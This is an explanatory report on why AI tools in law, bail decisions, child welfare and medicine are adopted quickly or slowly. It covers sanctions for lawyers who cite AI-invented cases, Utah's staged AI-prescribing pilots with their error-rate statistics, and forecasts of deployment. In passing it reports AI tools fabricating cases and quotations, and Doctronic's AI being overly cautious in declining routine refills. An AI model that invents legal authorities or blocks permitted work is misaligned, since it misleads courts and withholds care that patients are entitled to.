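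The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the decline, and says of the total, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". The latest figures will probably rise, though, because Charlotin evidently finds many decisions months after they appear. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total leaves 944 from earlier years, about 230 more than the database contained at the end of 2025.

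The mistakes may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law. Anyone can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but someone has to read a real case to find out that a brief misdescribes it. Fewer invented cases could therefore mean that lawyers are checking more, that the tools are better, or that people are missing the remaining errors.

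Punishment, policies and training don't reliably make lawyers check AI output. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again and then broke that promise in the next sentence. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When told that quotations in a brief were false, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

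Workload may be part of the explanation, since small firms often lack support staff and time. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. But small firms also make up much of the American legal profession, so the 90% doesn't by itself show that their lawyers are more careless.

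Some lawyers avoid AI tools. One interviewee in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. But an industry survey cited in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) found that most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI on the job. Answers from specialist research tools also need checking. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a 2025 article that found these tools gave false answers in 17% to 33% of tests, though they have probably improved since then.

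When a lawyer fails to check for errors, the opposing lawyer and the judge can still catch them. The opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look. Every case in Charlotin's database involves an error that somebody caught or suspected. But these checks can fail. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. Weeks later, the Georgia Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI.

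### Feedback, accountability and time

The three fields differ in whether professionals learn of their mistakes, what happens to them when they are wrong, and how long they have to decide.

| | Bail judges | Allegheny call workers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they can reject advice | Override the recommendation | Decide against the score | Check a citation and leave it out |
| Feedback | Possible for released defendants, never for detained ones | Possible for families that someone investigates | Quick if an opponent or judge checks, otherwise none |
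| Accountability | Public blame, and elections for some | A supervisor must approve some overrides | Fines, suspension and public embarrassment |
| Time | Hearings usually under five minutes | Enough to look at the records | Varies, often short in small firms |
| How outcomes were measured | Missed court dates and new arrests | Corrected scores and investigators' decisions | Court decisions about invented material |
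| Selectivity | Worse than the algorithm for 90% of judges | About 1.2 to 1.7 | Unknown |

Accountability is the least promising explanation for selective resistance. Lawyers face the clearest penalties, yet hundreds have failed to make a check that takes minutes. Accountability seems to change how often judges follow advice without making them better at choosing when to follow it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct changed little, and the judges soon returned to their usual habits.

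A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. Albright compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with similar cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's prediction of risk stayed the same. One explanation is that a judge gets less blame for a released defendant's later crime if the algorithm recommended release. This motive, like that of doctors who stick to customary care for fear of a lawsuit, has little to do with whether the advice is right.

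Time is a somewhat better explanation of the evidence. Allegheny's workers could look through a family's records, while the bail judges usually decided from a short report before the hearing began. But the best and worst judges worked in the same court under the same time pressure, so lack of time can't explain the difference between them. More time would also do little to help a judge who spent it on irrelevant details.

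Feedback is poor in all three fields, and the professionals who received the quickest feedback weren't clearly the most selective. A lawyer whose opponent exposes an invented case learns of the mistake immediately, but may already have filed many unchecked briefs without trouble. Judges could learn from the defendants they release, yet experienced judges did no better than newer ones. Doctors in the experiment with an invented disease saw every patient's outcome and still misjudged the AI's labels.

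Selective resistance seems most closely associated with a fourth factor, whether professionals have and use good information that the program lacks or has wrong. Allegheny's workers had the phone call and the original records. The better judges considered relevant facts that the algorithm left out. Lawyers have excellent independent information in legal databases, but it only offers protection if they check it. These three fields differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, though it also fits the physicians who rejected an AI's wrong answers when they saw that its citations didn't support them.

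If this explanation is right, the protection could weaken as people get used to the tools. Allegheny's workers had learned to judge families from the records before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would be as good at catching its errors, which can't be determined from the 2015–2017 data.

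## Policies that sped or slowed adoption

Governments sometimes remove obstacles to adopting a technology, by paying for it or waiving a rule, and sometimes add them. If these obstacles protect patients, removing them should lead to more harm. The largest such removal in recent medicine began in 2009, when the US Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to use electronic health records.

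### Paying for electronic records

In 2008, only about 9% of American general hospitals had even a basic electronic record system. Federal payments for adopting electronic records started in 2011 and eventually exceeded $30 billion. From 2015, hospitals that had not adopted them lost some Medicare income. By that year, 84% had a basic system.

Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) estimated how much of this growth the money caused by comparing eligible hospitals with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Adoption sped up from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points a year at eligible hospitals, and from 0.1 to 3.3 at the others. The difference between these increases, about 8 points a year, is the estimated effect of the programme. If doubts about safety had been holding the eligible hospitals back, the payments quickly overcame them.

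There is little sign that this rapid adoption increased patient deaths. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) compared 17 hospitals that switched to a new record system with 399 others in the same areas, and found no overall increase in deaths, readmissions or safety problems. Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) found in Medicare data from 2008 to 2013 that a hospital's death rate was 0.11 percentage points higher for each record function it had at the start, but then fell by 0.09 points a year per function. At that pace the disadvantage would disappear in a little over a year. Hospitals may have improved with practice, although the better-equipped ones may also have had sicker patients to begin with.

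The programme kept one check on software by letting hospitals claim only for certified products. However, a supplier could cheat on the certification test. The US Justice Department alleged that eClinicalWorks had done so by typing the 16 drug codes it needed directly into its program, instead of connecting it to a full drug database. The company paid $155 million in 2017 to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing. Software certified honestly could also have dangerous gaps. Classen and colleagues (2020) analysed tests in which hospitals entered simulated orders that could injure or kill a patient, and found that the average system handled 54% of them correctly in 2009 and 66% in 2018.

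### Order entry in three children's hospitals

Among other functions, the programme paid for computerised order entry, in which doctors type prescriptions into the record system instead of writing them by hand. This usually reduces mistakes. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* describes a review of 20 trials of electronic prescribing for children, 15 of which counted medication errors. Nine of the 15 found significantly fewer errors. The other six found differences that could be due to chance, with reductions in four and small increases in two. But fewer errors don't always mean fewer injuries. PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes a study of hospitalised children in which fewer serious errors reached patients but drug injuries did not fall.

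The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh had a much worse experience. In October 2002 it installed a commercial order-entry system in six days. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) compared death rates among children transferred from other hospitals in the 13 months before the change and the five months after it. The rate rose from 2.8% to 6.57%, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). Of the 548 children admitted after the change, 36 died, while about 15 would have died at the earlier rate.

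Before the change, staff could order drugs while a child was still on the way. Afterwards, they couldn't enter an order until the child had arrived and a clerk had completed the registration. Entering an order on a computer took longer than writing one by hand, which kept doctors and nurses away from the bedside. At about the same time, the hospital moved its drugs to a central pharmacy, so nurses could no longer take an urgent drug from a nearby supply.

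Seattle Children's Hospital introduced order entry about a year later. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths in its intensive care unit over 13 months. The hospital had prepared standard sets of orders that doctors could enter quickly, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Stanford's children's hospital introduced order entry in 2007, and Longhurst and colleagues (2010) reported that its death rate fell by about a fifth, with 36 fewer deaths than expected over 18 months. Other safety work at the hospital may account for some of that drop.

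These are before-and-after comparisons at single hospitals, and Pittsburgh's five months fell mostly in winter, when children's wards are busiest. But the explanation for the difference is convincing, because Seattle's steps addressed the delays that Pittsburgh had created. Waiting a year would not by itself have prevented those delays, since Pittsburgh's results did not appear in print until December 2005. A longer review of contracts would not have exposed the fault, which lay in how the software fitted into emergency care, but a rehearsal with one imaginary child arriving by ambulance probably would have.

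### Measures to speed AI up

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats slow adoption as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. It describes health care as "especially slow to adopt" and attributes this to distrust, poor understanding, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It proposes that agencies such as the FDA set up sandboxes, where companies could test AI quickly if they agreed to share data and results.

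| Measure | Date | Legal status | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Policy statement | Proposes sandboxes and a "try-first" culture |
| Medicare's ACCESS model | Announced December 2025 | Voluntary payment test | Pays for technology-supported care of chronic disease according to results |
| FDA's TEMPO pilot | Announced December 2025 | Selective non-enforcement of device rules | Lets some makers in ACCESS supply devices before authorisation while they collect data |
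| Health department's HTI-5 proposal | December 2025 | Proposed rule | Would end a duty on record suppliers to disclose how their AI models were built and tested |
| FDA's decision-support guidance | January 2026 | Non-binding guidance | Lets more software for professionals avoid device review |

In December 2025, the health department asked the public how regulation, payment and research could speed up AI in clinical care. In *Vital Signs* (2026), Jones Day expected the agency that runs Medicare to keep working to increase the use of digital health tools.

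These measures remove different obstacles to adoption. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest* (2025) describes ACCESS as a test of "outcome-aligned" payment. ACCESS gives companies a reason to measure whether patients improve. TEMPO lets a device be used early but collects data on it, which is roughly the limited launch that Gans's model supports.

The HTI-5 proposal would save suppliers some paperwork but remove information that buyers could use to reject bad tools. For instance, a hospital that saw antibiotic orders listed among the inputs to Epic's first sepsis model might have suspected the data leakage that made the model look accurate.

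The FDA's new guidance is harder to judge. The agency previously tended to treat software that gives a doctor a single recommendation as a device. It now says it will not enforce device rules on such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the doctor can check the reasoning. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists rejected fewer wrong answers when they saw a list, so the FDA's earlier preference for several options may have made doctors worse at catching the software's errors.

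Britain's finance minister, Rachel Reeves, wants the country to have the fastest AI adoption in the G7, according to The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*. The British medicines regulator runs a sandbox called AI Airlock, in which it works with a few makers of medical AI to find out what evidence their products need. The Irish Times article also cites an American poll in which 60% of registered voters thought AI use was moving too quickly and only 6% thought it was moving too slowly. A programme that ignores voters' views could lose public support after the first well-publicised injury, even though voters may not know which tools work.

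### State limits on AI therapy and insurance decisions

Several American states have made AI harder to adopt in health care. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI and barred licensed therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients on its own, though therapists may still use it for administrative work. Nevada passed a narrower law that year against presenting AI as a provider of mental health care. Utah allowed mental health chatbots but restricted what they may do with personal information and required them to disclose that they are AI. California's AB 489 restricts marketing that suggests an AI has clinical expertise, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

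Illinois's ban applies to therapy chatbots with good trial results as well as those with none. Heinz and colleagues (2025) had already published a randomised trial of one such chatbot, Therabot, in 210 adults. Those who used it reported larger improvements in depression and anxiety than those on a waiting list. This is weaker evidence than a trial against a human therapist would provide, but the Illinois law has no provision for allowing a chatbot even if stronger evidence emerges. The ban also probably misses much of the risk, since people in distress can still use general chatbots that aren't advertised as therapy.

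California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is better targeted. It lets health insurers use AI to help process requests for care, but only a licensed professional may decide that the care is medically unnecessary. This makes refusals harder without affecting approvals. The check makes sense because patients can't easily recognise a wrong refusal and the insurer saves money from it.

Whether mandatory professional review works depends on how carefully the reviewer does it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a simple algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A law can require professionals to sign off on a decision much more easily than it can make them consider it carefully. This also applies to the rule Texas has had since September 2025, which requires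 practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review its output.

The federal government could challenge all of these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, although an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

### Utah's refill pilot

A 2024 Utah law lets the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relax a state rule for one company's product for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In its application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce asks companies "What Utah statutes are causing friction for your product?" and requests evidence that the product will work. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that companies should be able to proceed "without waiting years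 and years for the government to figure itself out".

The first medical pilot let the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that supporters said this would save patients money and time, especially in rural areas with few doctors. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

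Utah's medical licensing board said it heard about the pilot only after the system was live. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor still approved every refill. That was a fair answer to the immediate worry, since the state would use the supervised stage to find out whether an unsupervised one is safe.

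The board's complaint was still useful. The office now discusses proposals with a working group from the board, and has raised the requirement for Doctronic to reach the second stage. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug. It now needs 250 in each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The revised contract also drops two drugs, one of them flecainide, which increased deaths in the CAST trial. The office doesn't say whether the board asked for either change.

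Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% to a doctor, who called 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Overall, the first reviewer agreed with the AI about 85% of the time, and more than half of the disagreements were over cases where the AI had been too cautious.

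The doctors worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review. The state's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents in about the first three months, but outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had left most measurements of them for later stages.

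### What 100 and 500 acne patients can show

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot that goes further, because its AI issues first prescriptions. It can choose only from a short list of acne creams and gels for adults, and it must pass severe cases and pregnant patients to a doctor. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

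1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passed on.

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

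Seeing no serious error in 100 cases is reassuring only up to a point. If the AI makes such errors at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. With 100 clean cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3%, and with 500 it is about 0.6%. An AI that made a serious error for one patient in 200 could easily get through the first stage.

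| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing at least one in 100 cases | Chance in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | over 99% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

These figures hold only if the doctors recognise every error. If they recognise only half, 500 clean reviews provide as much evidence as about 250 would if they caught every error, and the upper bound doubles to 1.2%. Having two doctors in the first stage makes a miss less likely, but it helps less if both see the AI's choice before forming their own opinion.

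The agreement target is a better filter for ordinary mistakes. If it allows up to five disagreements in the first 100 cases, an AI whose true agreement rate is 98% would pass 98% of the time, while one whose true rate is 90% would pass only 6% of the time. The first AI is about 17 times as likely to pass, a selectivity far higher than that of any of the hospital gates.

But whether Doctronic would meet a 95% target depends on how the state counts agreement. In the Doctronic pilot, a second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information before renewing, and usually disagreed with the first. Agreement was 91% counting only the first doctor's verdict, and 97% counting a renewal as acceptable if either doctor accepted it.

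Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If independent doctors had checked all of them and found no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.03%. But testing on old cases can't reveal problems that arise only in use, such as patients photographing their faces badly or misreading a question about pregnancy.

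The pilot also can't show much about benefit, because it has no comparison group and its first stage can end after four weeks. Acne creams often take two or three months to work.

These limits are tolerable for acne, because a wrong cream usually does little lasting harm. They would be inadequate for a blood thinner, where a rate of 0.6% would mean six serious errors for every 1,000 patients. A state that reused the figures of 100 and 500 in a riskier pilot would be relying on a level of confidence meant for acne. The Utah office says it demands more evidence as the risk rises.

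### Utah's stages and a moving cap

Utah's design resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive cap much more closely than the friction in the NHS projects did. Supervision loosens after good results, and a missed target stops it from loosening further. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to approving every prescription. Nolla also fits the theorem's assumption that the firm is keener to expand than the public would be. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) leaves the company liable for injuries, but patients would suffer them.

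The main difference is that the theorem caps how widely people use a technology, whereas Utah's stages limit how many prescriptions go unreviewed. The third stage has no announced ceiling on patients. Suppose that in this stage the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and three contain a serious error, a rate that 500 clean cases can't rule out. Doctors would check 100 of them and have a 26% chance of seeing an error that month. At 10,000 a month, they would check 1,000 and have a 95% chance, but about 30 patients a month would get a prescription with a serious error. A ceiling that rose after each clean sample would be closer to the theorem's cap, and would barely slow Nolla down if its product is as good as the company believes.

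Software updates create another difficulty. After the system was found to be too cautious, one of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more refills. That may well help patients, but the earlier cases are evidence only about the system before tuning. If a cap is loosened as evidence accumulates, it has to be tightened again, at least partly, when the product changes.

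### Making a delay informative

Utah combines several policies that regulators and hospitals could use separately. Each is meant to ensure that people learn something while a tool awaits adoption.

| Policy | What it can find | Main cost | How well it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Poor results on an organisation's own patients | Analysts' time, which small hospitals lack | Could have exposed Epic's first sepsis model, but couldn't detect CAD's small effects |
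| Payment conditional on evidence | Whether patients benefit | Years of restricted access, or payment for tools that fail | Limited use of the Wingspan stent until a trial showed harm |
| Staged release | Common errors, before many people meet them | Reviewers' time | Early results from Utah, with no comparison group |
| Mandatory incident reports | Faults that somebody notices | Paperwork, and a false sense of safety if reports are few | Misses silent failures |
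| Easy withdrawal | Nothing by itself, but limits harm once someone finds a fault | Disruption for patients, and less reason for companies to invest | Worked for drugs that one company controlled |

A hospital with a dedicated test environment could validate AI tools faster and better. Apell and colleagues recommend such environments after their interviews at Sahlgrenska, and they expect them to speed up routine use. They did not test the idea, but it is one of the few proposals that both sides of the argument could support.

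Payment policies have the longest record. Since 2020, German public insurers have had to pay for approved health apps, including provisionally approved ones whose makers have a year to finish a study showing a benefit. Most apps have entered provisionally, and several later left the list after failing to show a benefit. Patients got the good apps sooner, but insurers also paid for some that never showed a benefit. Similar policies in the United States often restrict access for too long. In 2013, Medicare limited payment for brain scans that detect amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, to patients in approved studies, and it kept that restriction until October 2023. Strategic delays need a deadline for a decision so that they don't continue after they stop being useful.

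Incident reports are easy to collect but find only some kinds of fault. Lyell and colleagues (2023) found 266 reports to the FDA between 2015 and October 2021 about devices that use machine learning, and 16% of them described harm to a patient. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these reports, because a nurse can report a program that crashes but not a cancer that the program and the radiologist both missed. Good definitions of harm help a little. For example, *HSB766*, an Iowa bill to license companies that provide clinical AI, includes "inappropriate triage or failure to escalate care". Random audits like Utah's would find many more unnoticed errors than reports alone.

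Withdrawing AI is easy only while the old way of working still exists. Utah can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, but doing so would be harder after AI had handled prescription refills for ten years.

### How much friction to remove

The best argument for removing obstacles to adoption is that few of them involve examining the tool. Electronic records spread within a few years once somebody paid for them, and national data show no disaster. Patients who can't see a doctor gain nothing from a rule that only a doctor may renew their prescription. Permanent human review is especially suspect because, in Fooken and colleagues' model, paying for unnecessary reviews can be a cheap way to win a profession's consent, and voters are less likely to notice it than a direct payment. Utah's staged approach partly addresses this problem, because review is reduced if the AI does well and the profession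 alone doesn't decide when.

The best case for keeping friction in adoption starts with the Pittsburgh hospital, where children may have died because nobody had checked how a new technology would affect emergency admissions, even though most of the evidence favoured it. National averages would have hidden any such harm. The FDA also found that it had put every application in one category of radiology software on hold, which suggests that companies submit weaker evidence than they think. Governments in a hurry may also fail to distinguish a data-protection form from a safety test. The HTI-5 proposal, for example, would cut a disclosure that buyers need.

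The case for removing a delay is stronger when no one is investigating anything during it, as was true of most of the delay in the NHS projects, than when it comes from a check with a record of finding faults, even a slow one. Speeding up the paperwork and using some of the saved time for a rehearsal or a silent trial would probably have helped patients at both Pittsburgh and hospital D.

Utah's office is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. That is sensible for any single pilot, but it leaves a large gap. The state collects careful monthly data on acne creams, while American clinicians consult OpenEvidence about far more dangerous decisions without any similar audit.

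## What friction implies for forecasts of deployment

No single adoption forecast for "AI in medicine" could have been right about both OpenEvidence and automated eye screening. About 40% of American doctors were using OpenEvidence each month within two and a half years, while automated eye screening had barely spread five years after the FDA authorised it.

### From capability to use

A deployment forecast needs three estimates: when AI will be able to do a task well enough, how long it will then take to gain a foothold, and how fast its use will spread after that. Forecasters often draw the spread as an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again near the end. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, uses the standard formula:

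a(t) = 1/(1 + ((1 − a₀)/a₀)e^(−κt))

Here a(t) is the share of eventual adoption reached after t years, a₀ is the share at the start, and κ sets the speed. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/κ years.

Two observations are enough to estimate κ. CAD's share of Medicare screening mammograms rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006, which implies about six years from 10% to 90%. Basic electronic records went from 9% of American hospitals in 2008 to 84% in 2015, which implies nearly eight. Federal money supported both, so a tool without such funding would probably spread more slowly.

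### A share of patients and a count of users

The nine practices behind the 17-year figure spread by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a practice takes 15.6 years to reach half of patients. OpenEvidence's monthly users doubled about every 80 days for 29 months. The first rate measures the share of patients reached and the second measures growth in users, so comparing them doesn't show that friction has almost disappeared.

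OpenEvidence started with 355 monthly users, and doubling is easy from such a small base. One more doubling after June 2026 would bring it to 1.4 million users, more than the number of doctors in the country, so growth has to slow. As a share of doctors, use rose from almost nothing to about 40%, or 17 percentage points a year, which is about five times the average for the nine practices.

Even this compares a share of doctors with a share of patients. The average physician user asks about 37 questions a month. Suppose a doctor sees 400 patients a month and each question concerns a different patient. Physician users would then consult OpenEvidence for about 9% of their patients. With 40% of doctors using it, that is nearly 4% of all patients, a gain of about 1.5 points a year. The 400 is a guess, many patients raise no question worth looking up, and use has grown much faster recently than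 that yearly average suggests. But counting patients instead of doctors changes the rate from five times the older one to half of it.

The two rates also describe different kinds of change. Starting to prescribe beta blockers changes patients' treatment, but a doctor can ask a chatbot a question and ignore the answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters should measure how much people use AI. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

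Their medical example is now dated. The guide notes that the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Most of OpenEvidence's growth came later, and about half of the questions it receives are about clinical decisions.

### Separate curves for separate tools

A better forecast would give each kind of tool its own adoption lag and speed. The years in this table run from when a tool is good enough to use, and the percentages are the share of clinicians or organisations that use it at all.

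| Kind of tool | Rough guide | Years to reach 10% | Years from 10% to 90% | Share after 2 years | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by individual clinicians | OpenEvidence | 1 | 4 | 25% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Assistive, bought by an organisation | CAD, electronic records | 4 | 7 | 3% | 17% | 83% | over 99% |
| Autonomous | Eye screening | 10 | 15 | 1% | 2.5% | 10% | 68% |

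The lags and speeds are round numbers, and those for autonomous tools are little more than guesses. The curve for individually chosen tools reaches about 35% after 29 months, close to OpenEvidence's actual 40%. CAD passed 10% about four years after the FDA approved it. The autonomous curve rises too fast to match eye screening, whose adoption was probably still well below 1% after five years.

On these curves, half of potential users have adopted the tools that clinicians choose individually after 3 years, purchased assistive tools after 7.5 years, and autonomous tools after 17.5 years. A forecaster who used the average of about 9 years for all three would predict adoption 6 years too late for individually chosen tools and 8 years too early for autonomous ones.

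A more accurate tool won't necessarily be adopted sooner, as the two versions of Epic's sepsis model showed. Payment and the amount of new work a tool creates are better predictors of adoption than accuracy. Policy can also speed up adoption, as in Utah, where an AI was renewing prescriptions about two years after the state passed its law.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, posted by the World Bank, set this remark beside a projection that radiology will grow for decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) reports that employment in radiology has grown since Hinton's remark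 and that radiologists are adopting AI enthusiastically.

The keynote describes Hinton as predicting that radiologists would be "basically extinct" in five years. His quoted remark is about what software would be able to do, but the advice to stop training radiologists assumes that hospitals would soon need fewer of them. Radiologists who began training in 2016 could still be working in the 2050s, so it is too early to say that the career was a safe choice for all of them. But if hospitals had followed the advice, they would be short of radiologists now.

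Friction explains only part of this failure. Rules like New York's keep software from reading mammograms alone, but radiologists have welcomed AI that assists them. Narayanan also points to demand, since people want more of a service when it becomes faster and cheaper. But demand would have to grow a lot to offset large savings in labor. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44%. If it did the same for all imaging, scans would have to rise by nearly 80% to keep the same number of radiologists busy. AI has probably saved radiologists much less work than that so far.

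Employment can also hold steady where professionals have little power to block a tool. Narayanan says that AI translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. Most translation requires no licence, and a customer can switch to software without a translator's permission. The number of people in a profession is therefore a poor measure of the friction AI faces there.

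### Disagreement about capability and about adoption

Narayanan still expects AI's economic effects to take decades, unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). Even then, he argues, no laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work. Medical treatments would still need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years, and organisations would have to connect AI to their existing systems.

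Narayanan's second argument is that the tools are still unreliable. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. An AI agent that completes the same 70% of tasks every time is useful for those tasks, but one with a 30% chance of failing at any task is much harder to use safely. If organisations hold back because of this unreliability, some of their caution is a response to real faults.

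Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change limits its effects more than capabilities do. They accept that slowing change can buy time, but object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

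The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a different explanation for AI's limited use. He says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models are still "worse than humans at almost everything", and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but can't do a video editor's job. On this view, use is low mainly because the models aren't good enough, and could rise quickly once they are.

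Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Patel thinks much of AI research can be checked in a similar way, so AI could soon speed up its own development.

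Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks such a rapid acceleration is less likely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in capability would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power, not about how fast hospitals or courts would adopt it. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In Patel's April 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the forecast was that artificial general intelligence would take another three decades.

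A larger group gave later dates in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting events.

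The panel's definition requires AI to be for sale at a reasonable price, but it doesn't require anyone to use it. A separate question about AI's impact by 2040 is closer to a deployment forecast. Experts gave a 70% chance that AI's impact by then would at least match that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity. They seem to expect large effects before most of them expect AGI.

The next table combines three of these forecasts with the adoption curves above. It treats each date as the moment AI becomes good enough for a profession's work, although the forecasters used different thresholds.

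| AI is good enough in | Half use individually chosen tools | Half use purchased assistive tools | Half use autonomous tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 (Patel) | 2033 | 2037 | 2047 |
| 2040 (Erdil) | 2043 | 2047 | 2057 |
| 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute experts) | 2053 | 2057 | 2067 |

Each forecast varies by up to 20 years depending on which view of capability it assumes, and by about 14 years depending on the kind of tool. The dates in the first two columns are too late for tools that are already useful, such as OpenEvidence.

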